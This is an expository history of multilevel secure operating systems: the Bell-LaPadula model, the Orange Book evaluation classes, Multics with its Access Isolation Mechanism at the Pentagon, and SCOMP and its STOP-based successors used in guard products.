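# Multilevel secure operating systems and their deployment record

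## Labels, clearances and the Orange Book classes

A multilevel secure operating system keeps data of several classifications on one computer and lets people with different clearances use it at the same time. The system labels every file and running program, and compares the labels before it allows access. Under this scheme, called mandatory access control, users cannot turn off the comparison, even for files they own. Most everyday systems instead use discretionary access control, under which a file's owner decides who may read it and can change that decision at any time.

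The United States military paid for much of the early research, and defense and intelligence agencies have been the main customers since. AI laboratories now have a related problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because many employees need to use the weights and anyone who copies them has the model.

### Shared computers and the malicious user

Early computers ran one job at a time, so operators could clear the memory and lock up the tapes between a secret job and an unclassified one. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, ended that arrangement. Dozens of people worked at terminals in different rooms or buildings, and their programs and data were in the same main memory.

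MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first clear statement of the problem to a 1967 conference, where Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that an operating system for classified work had to treat its users' programs as hostile. Some products of the time stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. This was acceptable for a university that wanted to contain programming errors, but not for classified data, where reading is the main danger. In the same period, a large defense contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy on such sharing.

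The Department of Defense set up a task force in October 1967 under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its February 1970 report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, is usually called the Ware Report. The task force concluded that the technology of the day could protect a closed system, in which cleared users worked at guarded consoles over protected lines, but not an open system, which had uncleared users at unguarded consoles. It advised against putting classified data on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

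As a fallback, it described running the machine at one classification at a time. This was slow because at each change the operators had to disconnect disks, log everyone off, run blank paper through the printers, and change or protect the ribbons.

The Ware panel had described the problem, but Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division said, "They offer almost nothing by way of solutions" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger). In 1972 he commissioned a second panel, which published its report as *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson 1972). The panel's main concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. The Air Force avoided this threat by clearing everyone on a machine to the level of its most sensitive data, or by buying separate machines. The panel thought a real solution might cut the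 cost of the computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. In the second volume, Anderson describes the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon as acutely vulnerable because users there wrote and ran their own programs.

The panel had little faith in repairing insecure systems. "Tiger teams", groups that the government paid to break into its own systems, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. A failed attack would not have proved a system secure, since the result depended on the team's skill. Anderson concluded that a system not designed for security from the start had little chance of becoming secure later.

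The panel's alternative was the reference monitor, Schell's idea for a mechanism that must check every attempt by any program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device. It must also be tamperproof and small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The security kernel is the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor. It works as a small, primitive operating system underneath the ordinary one. Every access that matters to security must go through the kernel, so mistakes in the ordinary system cannot break the policy. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, wrote an early demonstration kernel for the Air Force on a PDP-11/45 minicomputer. It had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Later kernels were much larger.

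### Labels, dominance and the two rules

Kernels enforce a rule based on military practice, which uses ordered levels (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) and compartments. Each compartment, or category, limits information on a particular subject to people who need to know it. A label is a pair (*l*, *C*), where *l* is a level and *C* is a set of categories, possibly empty.

One label dominates another when it is at least as high and covers at least as many subjects:

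(*l*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*l*₂, *C*₂) if and only if *l*₁ ≥ *l*₂ and *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁.

Dominance is a partial order, which means that some pairs of labels have no ranking. Two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two categories, Nuclear and Crypto, yield eight labels, because each level can go with no category, either one, or both. Top Secret {Nuclear} dominates Secret {Nuclear}, but neither Top Secret {Nuclear} nor Secret {Crypto} dominates the other.

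Between 1972 and 1976 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the model that most later systems followed. It speaks of subjects, the active processes that work for a user, and objects, the files and devices they act on. Its two mandatory rules are these:

- A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. Bell and LaPadula called this the simple security property; the usual nickname is "no read up".
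- A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's. This is the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down".

A discretionary check comes on top. Even when the labels allow an access, an access matrix must also permit it.

*The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model in modern notation and distinguishes a user's fixed clearance from the current level, which the user chooses for a session and which the clearance must dominate. The simple security property compares an object's level with the user's clearance. The *-property compares it with the current level, for both reading and writing, and applies to every subject that the system does not specially trust.

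Suppose an analyst with the clearance Top Secret {Nuclear} logs in at that label. The kernel treats her processes as follows.

| File | Label | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead data | Top Secret {Nuclear} | Yes | Yes |
| Site schedule | Secret {Nuclear} | Yes | No, the file's level is lower |
| Cipher inventory | Secret {Crypto} | No, she lacks Crypto | No, neither label dominates |
| Joint assessment | Top Secret {Nuclear, Crypto} | No, she lacks Crypto | Only by adding text blindly |

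The last row follows from the rules, though it looks odd. Appending to a file that one cannot read moves information upward, which doesn't harm secrecy. Ordinary editing requires both reading and writing, so the two labels must dominate each other, which is possible only when they are equal.

The paper system trusts a cleared officer not to copy a Top Secret page into a Secret folder, so the ban on writing down would be hard to justify if people were the only subjects. But programs are also subjects, and they can't be trusted in the same way, because a program may do its advertised job and secretly do something else. Daniel Edwards, the NSA's representative on the Anderson panel, introduced the term Trojan horse for such a program.

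A colleague with only a Secret {Nuclear} clearance could give the analyst a useful text formatter with a hidden instruction to copy whatever it opens into the site schedule, which the colleague owns and can read. Discretionary control would allow every step of this theft, because the colleague has granted the analyst permission to write to the schedule and the formatter runs with the analyst's permissions.

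With labels, the formatter starts as a process at the analyst's current level, Top Secret {Nuclear}. The kernel lets it open the warhead data because the labels are equal. The kernel then refuses to let it open the schedule for writing, because the schedule's label, Secret {Nuclear}, does not dominate Top Secret {Nuclear}. If the analyst had logged in at Secret {Nuclear}, the formatter could have written to the schedule but not read the warhead data, whatever her clearance. These checks work even if nobody knows the formatter is hostile, which matters because checking every program for hidden instructions is infeasible in practice.

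### Trusted subjects and covert channels

The rules were too strict for some of the operating system's own work. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of the print spooler, the program that collects output from users and passes it to the printers. To handle a Top Secret document, the spooler must run at Top Secret. The *-property then forbids it to write to the queue of a Secret or an unclassified printer. The designers could build a complete printing path for every label, which is expensive, or they could exempt the spooler from the *-property and rely on it never to mix up documents.

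When MITRE's team applied the Bell-LaPadula model to its PDP-11/45 kernel, it found that some processes needed an exemption from the no-write-down rule, and it added the exemption to the model. A trusted subject is a process that may break this rule because its developers have given reasons to believe it will not leak information. Backup programs and network interfaces usually need the same privilege.

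Each exemption adds risk, because an attacker can use a flaw in a trusted subject to move data to a lower security level even when the kernel works correctly. Evaluators therefore have to look beyond the kernel to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, software and firmware whose failure could break the policy, including every trusted subject. A system with a tiny kernel can still have a large TCB.

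A covert channel is a way to send data through a shared resource that was not meant for communication. For instance, a Top Secret program can lock and unlock an unclassified file in a pattern, and an unclassified program can read the pattern as ones and zeros by noting when its attempts to write to the file fail.

### System Z

Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every change of state preserves them, every state it can reach obeys them. Some advocates took the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

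John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory twice disputed the inference that a model is secure because the Basic Security Theorem holds for it. His 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* reversed the *-property so that it permitted copying secrets into unclassified files, then proved the same theorem for the reversed version. The theorem follows from induction, so it holds for bad definitions of security as well as good ones.

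Two years later, *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) gave a sharper example, a System Z with a single operation. Whenever a subject requests any kind of access to any object, the system lowers every label to the bottom of the scale and grants the request. Because all labels are then equal, the new state breaks neither rule. System Z is therefore secure by the model's definition, even though it lets every subject access every object.

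McLean rejected the defense that labels in the Bell-LaPadula model are not supposed to change, a condition known as tranquility. He argued that the 1976 statement of the model does not contain this condition, that one of its own rules for the Multics operating system violates it, and that a system that never allowed relabeling would be too rigid to use.

Bell replied in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988) that the model was an abstraction meant to cover only three chosen aspects of security. The first volume of the work, from 1973, included tranquility, and designers who want it can add it in its strict form or in a weaker one that lets authorized subjects change labels. Bell also argued that mass downgrading can be legitimate. For example, forward observers may carry a computer that, when capture is imminent, overwrites every file and then marks the empty files Unclassified.

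The example is a good one, but it also supports McLean's argument. As Bell notes, the model represents the relabeling but not the overwriting. It therefore describes a machine that erases its files before relabeling them and a machine that skips that step identically. A proof that a system follows the two rules doesn't show that its relabeling is safe, so evaluators must separately examine every operation that can change a label and everyone who may invoke it.

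### What each class required

By the late 1970s the Pentagon had a security concept and a model, and it wanted computer makers to build them into commercially available products. This required a published standard and someone to evaluate the products. After a dispute over whether a civilian agency should do this work, the department placed a computer security center inside the NSA. The center, called the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) from 1985, examined vendors' products and rated them against the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book.

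*DoD Standard 5200.28*, the Department of Defense's 1985 revision, defined a rating as a description of a product, not as authorization for any particular site to put classified data on it. The authority responsible for the site still had to make that decision.

The criteria have four divisions, D to A, and seven classes. The table combines the official summary, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), with some details from the 1985 text.

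| Class | What it adds in function | What it adds in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Nothing |
| C1, discretionary security protection | Owners can limit access to their files; meant for cooperating users with data of the same sensitivity | A test plan, test procedures and results from the developer |
| C2, controlled access protection | Access control down to the single user, individual login, an audit trail, no leftover data in reused storage | Little beyond C1 |
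| B1, labeled security protection | Labels, mandatory access control over named subjects and objects, correct labels on exported data | At least an informal model of the policy; removal of the flaws that testing finds |
| B2, structured protection | Mandatory control over all subjects and objects, stronger authentication, support for separate operator and administrator functions | A formal policy model, a descriptive specification of the TCB, covert channel analysis, strict control of changes to the product |
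| B3, security domains | Lists that can deny named people access, alarms from the audit system, recovery procedures, a security administrator | A TCB that meets the three reference monitor conditions and leaves out code that security does not need; a convincing argument that the specification fits the model |
| A1, verified design | Nothing | A formal specification, verified against the policy model; tighter control of changes; secure distribution to customers |

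The step from C2 to B1 makes a system multilevel. The department considered division B, but not division C, suitable for users with different clearances. The classes above B1 mostly add evidence that the protection works. A B1 system and an A1 system apply much the same rules to a Secret file, but the buyer of an A1 system has more reason to think that a clever attacker cannot get around them. The official summary describes B2 as "relatively resistant to penetration" and B3 as "highly resistant", but makes no such claim for B1.

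The National Research Council also criticized the scheme for concentrating on preventing disclosure, paying too little attention to data integrity, and giving vendors no credit for protection beyond the stated requirements.

Class A1 required the vendor to show, with a verification tool endorsed by the NCSC, that a specification of what the TCB does agreed with the policy model. It did not require a proof that the running program agreed with the specification, so the vendor had to support that step with testing and informal argument.

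In 1979 G. H. Nibaldi of MITRE sketched a more ambitious scale of classes, whose upper levels extended formal proof to the source code and some form of analysis to the compiled code. The available tools were inadequate for this. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate, based on one of the few completed code proofs, that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines per working day. The program in that proof had a little over 4,000 lines, or about 670 to 2,000 days of work at those rates, and the kernels that vendors were planning were considerably larger. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists in the world. A class A2 with code proof was expected to follow later but was never added.

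Specialists disagreed about whether the compromise made sense. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected most to projects where one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification and proved things about it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest gain came from finding flaws in the design. He added that by the time anyone had proved a system from top to bottom, its vendor would be three or four versions ahead.

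The productivity figures make Neumann's case for starting with the design persuasive, but it does not resolve the complaint about separate teams. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that design verification and construction tended to diverge in the early A1 projects. An A1 rating is therefore strong evidence about a design but weaker evidence about the program on the customer's machine.

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that later replaced the Orange Book, separated function from assurance. A protection profile lists what a product must do, while an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates only how rigorously the evaluators examined it. An EAL4 certificate therefore does not show that a product supports labels unless the evaluators also checked it against a profile that requires them, such as the Labeled Security Protection Profile, which carried over the functions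 of class B1.

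## Multics at the Air Force Data Services Center

The first long deployment of mandatory labels was at the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon. The center ran computers for Air Force headquarters and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, whose data ranged from unclassified to Top Secret. It kept each level on its own machine, which was expensive.

The Air Force chose Multics for a shared system. MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric had begun this time-sharing system in 1965, and Honeywell acquired it with General Electric's computer division. The Multics site opened in November 1973, before the system had labels. A team from Honeywell, MITRE and the Air Force had spent that summer working out how to add them. *Design for Multics Security Enhancements* (Whitmore, Bensoussan and colleagues, 1973) set the goal of letting Secret and Top Secret users share one system, with reasonable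 assurance that no Top Secret information could reach a person cleared only to Secret.

On a multilevel system, a programmer with a Secret clearance can write a model, and an analyst can run it on Top Secret data and keep the results where the programmer cannot read them. With separate machines, someone would have to carry each new version of the model from one to the other.

The team assumed that no user would make a concerted effort to defeat the controls, and it did not claim that the system could resist penetration. Every registered user would have a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The Air Force would protect the machine room and all terminal rooms to the Top Secret level and encrypt the lines between them, and only operators would handle tapes and disks. The team excluded hardware changes, a general defense against Trojan horses, and the "high-water mark" of the earlier ADEPT-50 system,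 under which a user's level rose as he opened more sensitive files.

### The Access Isolation Mechanism

Honeywell built the design into Multics as the Access Isolation Mechanism (AIM). The 1973 design allowed seven levels and 16 categories, and the version the government later evaluated had eight levels and 18 categories.

The only subjects in Multics are processes, and a process gets its label at login. The system looks up four limits: the user's clearance, the clearance of the project that pays for the session, the user's clearance within that project, and the highest label the terminal may handle. It then assigns the lowest of the four levels and the categories common to all four. The user may request a lower label but not a higher one. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance at a Secret terminal can therefore get a Secret process at most.

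A process keeps the same label for its whole life, so a user must start a new process to work at another label. The system prints the label on her terminal when the process starts and when it ends normally, so she is less likely to type Top Secret text into a Secret file by mistake. The limit on each terminal's label also makes a stolen password less useful. A thief who has access only to Secret terminals can read or damage another user's Secret files but cannot reach that user's Top Secret files.

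Multics stores data in segments, which roughly correspond to files. A segment has the same label as the directory that contains it, and only a process with that exact label can create a segment there. When a process first tries to access a segment, the core of the operating system compares the process's label with the segment's. It also checks the segment's access control list, which names the people who need to know the contents. This core runs in ring 0, the most privileged of eight layers that the hardware keeps separate.

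Ring 0 then writes the permitted kinds of access into a descriptor, and the processor checks the descriptor on every later reference to the segment, so most checks happen in hardware. If someone changes the permissions, the system invalidates the descriptor and ring 0 recalculates the access. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of Honeywell Multics* (1986) called the overhead of the security design insignificant but gave no figure.

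The label comparison has four possible results. Reading, executing and writing a segment also require permission on its access control list.

| Process label compared with object label | Read or execute a segment | Write to a segment | Send a short message to a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process label is higher | Yes | No | No |
| Object label is higher | No | No | Yes |
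| Neither dominates | No | No | No |

Unlike the Bell-LaPadula rules, AIM bans blind writing to segments with a higher label, because a Secret process could use it to destroy Top Secret files. A process may still send short messages to a process with a higher label, because they do not overwrite anything.

Directories were harder to label because they hold information about the files and directories inside them. A directory's label had to dominate its parent's. If an unclassified directory could lie inside a Secret one, a Secret process could send a signal by renaming the outer directory, because an unclassified process could see that the path to the inner one had changed.

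To store Top Secret files in a Secret part of the directory tree, a user creates an empty directory while working at Secret and upgrades it to Top Secret. From then on, only Top Secret processes can list the directory or put files in it. Its name keeps the Secret label, because a Top Secret process that could change the name could use it to pass information to Secret processes. The rest of its entry, including its access control list and its size, takes the Top Secret label.

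Whitmore and colleagues found one covert channel that they chose not to close. Multics charged the disk pages of an upgraded directory to the quota of a directory above it, which had a lower label. A Top Secret program could add entries until the upgraded directory grew, and a Secret program could see the growth in the quota count. Each directory could pass only about six bits before someone had to delete and recreate it. Closing the channel completely would have required redesigning the quota system, so the team proposed auditing the creation of upgraded directories instead.

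### Processes that bypass the checks

The design made several system processes trusted subjects, each with specific exemptions:

- The system control process, which logs users in, runs as unclassified. It may receive messages from processes at every label, and it may read Top Secret backup tapes when it rebuilds the file system after a crash.
- The I/O coordinator, which manages printing and other output, runs at the lowest possible label. It may read and delete requests at every label.
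- The retriever, which restores lost files from tape, runs at the highest label and may write files back at any label.
- Two repair processes for emergencies run at the highest label and may write down. Only the system security officer was to keep their passwords, and to change them after each use.

Only the security officer could lower a file's label. A separate system administrator registered users and kept the accounts but could not assign clearances.

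The designers exempted only the print spooler's coordinator, which sorts the requests, from the ordinary rules. Each printer has its own driver process, which reads and prints the files. The driver runs at the printer's label under the ordinary rules, so a programming error in the driver of a Secret printer cannot make it print a Top Secret file.

The team considered two ways to grant exemptions. A switch that turned off the checks for a whole process was easy to build but gave the process more power than it needed. A separate ring 0 function for each exempt operation was safer but required changing much of the existing software. The team expected to use a mix of the two. In the finished system, a process had to set privilege bits before it could bypass a control, and the system logged every change to the bits.

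### Project Guardian

In June 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported on the Air Force's attempts to penetrate Multics. They concluded that the system was acceptable for Secret and Top Secret users in a benign setting, but that an open system would need a restructured, certifiably secure Multics.

The main obstacle to certification was the amount of trusted code. In 1974 ring 0 had about 44,000 lines and the trusted processes another 10,000, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history to which many of the participants contributed. Much of that code had nothing to do with security. For example, the original developers had put the dynamic linker, which connects programs to the subroutines they call, in ring 0 for efficiency. MIT researchers who audited the supervisor around the same time found at least eight exploitable flaws of a single type, in which a user's program could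 supply a value and then change it after the system checked it but before the system used it.

Schell started Project Guardian in 1975 to build a version of Multics around a small security kernel. The plan was to begin with Multics with AIM. MIT would experiment with moving functions out of ring 0, and Honeywell would design the new structure. The partners would then write a formal specification of the kernel, verify that it matched the security model, build the kernel and certify that the code complied with the specification. *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics* (Schroeder, 1975) is an interim report on this work to the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

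MIT's prototypes suggested that the kernel could shrink by about half, with a noticeable loss of speed. Then, in 1976, the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division to discontinue its computer security research, and Guardian lost its sponsor. The participants published a draft kernel specification without formal approval so that the work would not be lost. None of MIT's simplifications reached the product, because Honeywell would still have had to solve the performance problems and lacked the resources. (SCOMP, which Schell had started as a secure front-end processor for Multics, survived as a separate system.)

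The Data Services Center therefore continued to rely on a large ring 0 that nobody could analyze completely. Ring 0 performed the same checks as a reference monitor but did not meet the Anderson panel's standard for one.

### The deployment

Honeywell first shipped AIM in 1976 as part of the standard product, so every Multics system contained it. The Air Force had insisted on a commercial product because it wanted a low price and wanted to benefit from the maintenance Honeywell did for other customers. AIM's checks always ran, but they had no effect until a site gave some of its users and data a label above the lowest one.

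MITRE's *A Security Compliance Study of the Air Force Data Services Center Multics* (December 1976) compared the system with the Defense Department's security directive and manual. It found the system suitable for unclassified through Top Secret data if every user had a Secret or Top Secret clearance. The study checked features against a list and did not attempt to break in. The site had one routine test of its own, a program called the subverter. It ran periodically as an ordinary job, tried illegal instructions and alerted the operator if the hardware responded wrongly.

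The installation grew for more than a decade. In September 1982 the Air Force announced a $57.1 million award to Honeywell to fund the systems over their life cycle. The site then had 12 Multics processors and had recently ordered four more. The money also paid for maintenance, training and on-site Honeywell analysts. By 1988 there were six systems. According to an officer who served there from 1983 to 1988, four were multilevel and two were unclassified, but Van Vleck counts only two multilevel systems.

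The staff used the machines for budget and program analysis, wartime manpower planning and simulations of air combat, one of which had more than 200,000 lines of Fortran. They did much of this work with a large data analysis package called the Consistent System.

AIM could not protect data on hardware removed from the secure area. During one upgrade, technicians wheeled the old core memory, which retains data without power, out of the Top Secret area and left it in a hallway. A Honeywell engineer recalls that the technicians had erased it first but that no one from the Air Force had watched, so they had to reinstall the cabinets and erase the memory again.

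### The B2 evaluation

Formal evaluation of Multics began in December 1982, eight months before the government published the Orange Book. The Orange Book used the Data Services Center's Multics as its example of class B2, so many people expected the evaluation to be straightforward, but it took 33 months. Van Vleck dates the rating to September 1, 1985, although Olin Sibert, a consultant on the evaluation team, remembers a certificate in July. The final report followed on June 1, 1986.

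The team tried to penetrate the system between February and July 1984. It proposed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. About a quarter of the confirmed flaws were meaningfully exploitable. According to the National Computer Security Center, all were errors of implementation, not design.

Sibert had expected to find nothing serious, but he wrote a working attack on the evening after the first day of discussion. He remembers five flaws in all that let a logged-in user take over the system. By his estimate, the team spent one to two person-years on the search. The Data Services Center's live systems were running the same release at the time and held Top Secret data.

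Covert channels also proved faster than the six-bit quota channel of 1973. One participant wrote a tool that sent data from Top Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, roughly ten characters a second. Keith Loepere of Honeywell responded with a program that slowed the whole system when it detected use of a known channel.

Honeywell could fix most of the penetration flaws easily, but some required features were missing. Multics did not adequately audit successful accesses or control administrative roles. Honeywell also lacked functional tests for the security features, sufficient design documents and strict control over software changes. Its *Multics Technical Bulletin MTB-662*, written during the penetration tests, listed the functional deficiencies the evaluators had found and scheduled the corrections for release MR11. Programmers rewrote the facility that passes messages between users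 because an audit found too many problems to fix one by one.

Honeywell and the evaluators also built a test suite of more than 64,000 lines. It exercised about 700 entry points into the trusted code and exposed another 72 flaws, most of them harmless. After the rating, every change to security software required a second audit by specially trained staff and a rerun of the security tests, which made changes more expensive.

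The link between the system and its formal model was also weak. David Bell, who had helped develop the Bell-LaPadula model and was at the NSA during the evaluation, found nothing that connected the model to the Honeywell design documents that cited it. While the evaluation was under way, he volunteered to draft a cross-reference that matched each function of the system to one or more rules in the model, which was evidence that class B2 required. Honeywell's designers corrected his draft, pointing out functions he had wrongly included and others nobody had listed.

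Multics's B2 rating should carry less weight than a B2 rating normally would. Sibert says that the people who wrote the criteria tried to ensure that Multics could pass, and that the evaluators made many compromises to finish, relying on promises of later tests and documents. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that the design documents were incomplete and expected the rest with the next release. Honeywell canceled Multics in the same month as the final report, and by Sibert's account the promised work was never done. The evaluation still found and removed serious flaws that had survived years of careful development. Class B3 would have required the restructuring of ring 0 that Guardian had planned.

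### Favorable conditions

The five critical flaws suggest that a skilled and hostile user could have taken Top Secret data from the system before 1984. The Air Force relied on clearances to keep such people out. The labels mainly prevented mistakes and stopped users from browsing above their clearance, which did not require a flawless ring 0. The system would have been much riskier with uncleared users.

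The small number of levels kept daily work manageable. In the 1973 design, every label in use needed its own print queue, and operators had to match tapes to drives by color and change the card stock whenever they changed the card punch's label. A user who worked at both Secret and Top Secret could update a mailbox or a personal settings file at only one of those levels. A dozen combinations of levels and categories would have multiplied these chores.

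The workload probably helped too. Budget analyses and combat simulations can read data at lower labels and store their results at a higher one, which the rules allow. Work that regularly had to move results to a lower label would have required the security officer to intervene each time.

The Air Force was also an unusually committed customer. It had helped to design AIM, lent the evaluators a test system and kept buying processors for a decade. But because it had chosen a commercial product, the deployment depended on Honeywell's plans for its other customers. In January 1987 the Pentagon was preparing to request bids to replace 21 large Honeywell computers, 15 of which ran Multics (a count that apparently treats each processor as a computer). Major Chuck Bowen, who ran the bid, said that Honeywell would not support the equipment after 1988. Honeywell was developing another operating system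 for different hardware, with some of the functions of Multics, but did not expect it until 1989. The Pentagon had not yet decided what would take over the security functions.

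## SCOMP and its descendants in guard products

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was a minicomputer with its own security kernel. It was planned as the front end for Multics, where it would handle communication lines that carried traffic of several classifications. Honeywell's *Secure Communications Processor Specification* (1976) set out the requirements. Honeywell later made SCOMP a separate product, and it became the first system to receive an A1 rating. Its operating system, STOP, is still sold. BAE Systems, the current owner, builds it into guards, which are devices that inspect data and control whether it can pass between networks of different classification.

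### The security protection module

Honeywell built SCOMP from the DPS 6, an ordinary 16-bit Honeywell minicomputer, by changing the processor's firmware and adding a security protection module that checked every memory access and every input or output operation. *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987) describes this hardware most fully.

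A SCOMP program uses virtual addresses, which the module translates with a table of descriptors. Each descriptor gives the location and size of a block of memory. It also specifies whether the process may read, write or execute the block, and from which of the machine's four privilege rings. Every process has its own set of descriptors and can reach only the memory they cover.

The module applied similar checks to devices. A disk controller can copy data into memory without the processor's help, so on most machines of the time the software that commanded it had to be trusted. On SCOMP, the module could either check a request once and then give the device a fixed range of memory, or check each memory reference the device made. The first method was faster but worked only within a block that a single descriptor covered. Because of these checks, Honeywell could let unprivileged programs issue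 three input and output commands that the ordinary DPS 6 reserved for privileged programs.

Programs called more privileged software through a special instruction. The module allowed a call only to the first location of a segment for which the caller had a descriptor, so a program could not jump past the checks at the start of a kernel routine. Before using an address supplied by the caller, the kernel executed another instruction that made the module apply the caller's privileges, instead of the kernel's, to the next instruction. Otherwise, a program could have passed the address of data it was not allowed to read and had the kernel fetch it.

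In outline, a Secret program reads an Unclassified file as follows:

1. The program calls the kernel and names the file. The module checks the call, and the kernel reads the program's arguments with the program's own privileges.
2. The kernel compares the labels. Secret dominates Unclassified, so the program may read the file but not write to it. The kernel's discretionary check must also allow the access.
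3. The kernel sets up a descriptor for the file's data with read permission on and write permission off, then returns control to the program.
4. The program reads the data with ordinary instructions. The module checks the descriptor at each reference, and it blocks any attempt to write.

As in Multics, software compares the labels once and hardware enforces the result. This keeps the kernel out of most memory references, but the hardware checks still take time. A single reference can require up to three descriptors, although the module keeps copies of those in frequent use. Switching processes takes more work. The module stops the processor, fetches the new process's descriptors and discards its stored copies of the old ones, while the processor saves one set of 26 registers and loads another. Landwehr and colleagues report about 22 microseconds for a task switch on Intel's 80286 processor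 but give no timing for SCOMP. SCOMP's design would probably have slowed a time-sharing machine with many active users more than one running a few long-lived processes.

SCOMP had no spare hardware. If the module or the processor failed, the system shut down so that it would not run unprotected. Honeywell designed the module to run for more than 20,000 hours, or over two years, between failures.

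### The A1 evaluation

The kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 lines of C, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Together, they were well under half the size of the trusted code in Multics in 1974, but still too large to formally verify at the code level, which class A1 did not require.

Honeywell requested the evaluation between July and September 1982, according to Padilla and Benzel's *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* (1985). The Orange Book appeared about a year later. While the evaluation was still going on, Benzel pointed out in *Analysis of a kernel verification* (1984) that no one had evaluated a system against the A1 verification requirements before.

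The verification took much effort. An account that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote describes the tools as slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely. In many places people had to do "tedious hand analysis". The A1 rating therefore depended partly on the kind of human reasoning that formal tools were supposed to check. Parts of the specification also described hardware functions, so the argument for the design assumed that Honeywell had built those circuits correctly.

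Sources disagree about the date of the rating. Landwehr and colleagues place it in December 1984, and MacKenzie and Pottinger in 1985. The evaluation report, dated September 23, 1985, describes the rating as already assigned. The evaluation center most likely awarded the rating in December 1984 and issued the report nine months later, the same interval as for Multics. If so, the evaluation took a little over two years, and the report appeared about three years after Honeywell's request.

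The developers had corrected every implementation flaw that testing exposed, but Padilla and Benzel said they did not guarantee that none remained. The rating also covered a trusted path, which let users be sure they were communicating with the system itself and not with a program that imitated it. The trusted path became the secure attention key in later versions.

### Fewer than 30 sales

MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even on them. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add 5 percent at best to the market for a B3 system. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

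The figure was only a marketing estimate, but it is plausible because customers would have paid more, and probably waited longer, for a system with the same functions.

Demand for B3 systems was also limited. A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government requests for proposals often implied strong security requirements, which officials later waived or weakened. By the time an evaluated system came to market, it was expensive and technically behind its ordinary competitors, so an agency that could get a waiver had good reason to buy something else.

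### From minicomputers to Linux programs

HFS Inc. produced the XTS-200, which earned a B3 rating, and then merged with Wang in 1995. That year Wang Federal received a B3 rating for the XTS-300, which ran a Unix-like version of STOP. The XTS-300 was the first B3 system on standard PC hardware, according to Route Fifty's *New Wang PC with secure OS earns NSA's B3 security rating* (1995). Wang built it from commodity parts around a 50-megahertz Intel 486 processor.

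By then, an ordinary Intel processor could do much of what Honeywell had needed a special module for. Landwehr and colleagues had already described the relevant features in the 80286, an earlier member of the same family. In protected mode, the 80286 looks up a descriptor for every memory reference and checks the privilege level, type of access and size limit. Unlike SCOMP, it allows only sufficiently privileged tasks to issue input and output instructions, which leaves more of the device control to trusted software.

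The next model, the XTS-400, belonged to DigitalNet Corporation and then to BAE Systems. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, names both companies in its *DigitalNet Corporation XTS-400, Release 6.1.E Validation Report*.

The XTS-400 ran on servers with Intel Xeon processors and could run many Linux programs unchanged, so developers often wrote and tested a program on an ordinary Linux machine and then copied it over. Linux compatibility made the trusted computing base larger. NIAP's *Validation Report BAE Systems Information Technology, Inc. XTS-400 Version 6.4.U4* (2008) lists four layers of security software, all of which the evaluators had to examine: the kernel, the system services, a set of trusted programs and the Linux-like interface.

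The system had 16 levels and 64 categories for secrecy, and a second set of labels for integrity. The second set followed the Biba model, which reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules. A process may not write to an object of higher integrity or read one of lower integrity, so untrustworthy programs and data cannot corrupt important files. STOP used these labels to protect its audit trail and settings, and to separate the operator's powers from the administrator's.

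The XTS-400 also had a graphical desktop, but all windows on the screen had to share one label, and users could not cut and paste between labels. Administrators had to leave the desktop to run trusted commands. An analyst who worked at several levels all day would have found this awkward.

STOP received several Common Criteria certificates. The first, for version 6.0.E, dates from March 15, 2004, according to sec-certs, a database of certification records. Version 6.1.E followed on March 1, 2005, at EAL5 augmented. Its sec-certs record lists the certificate as archived, with an expiry date of September 6, 2012.

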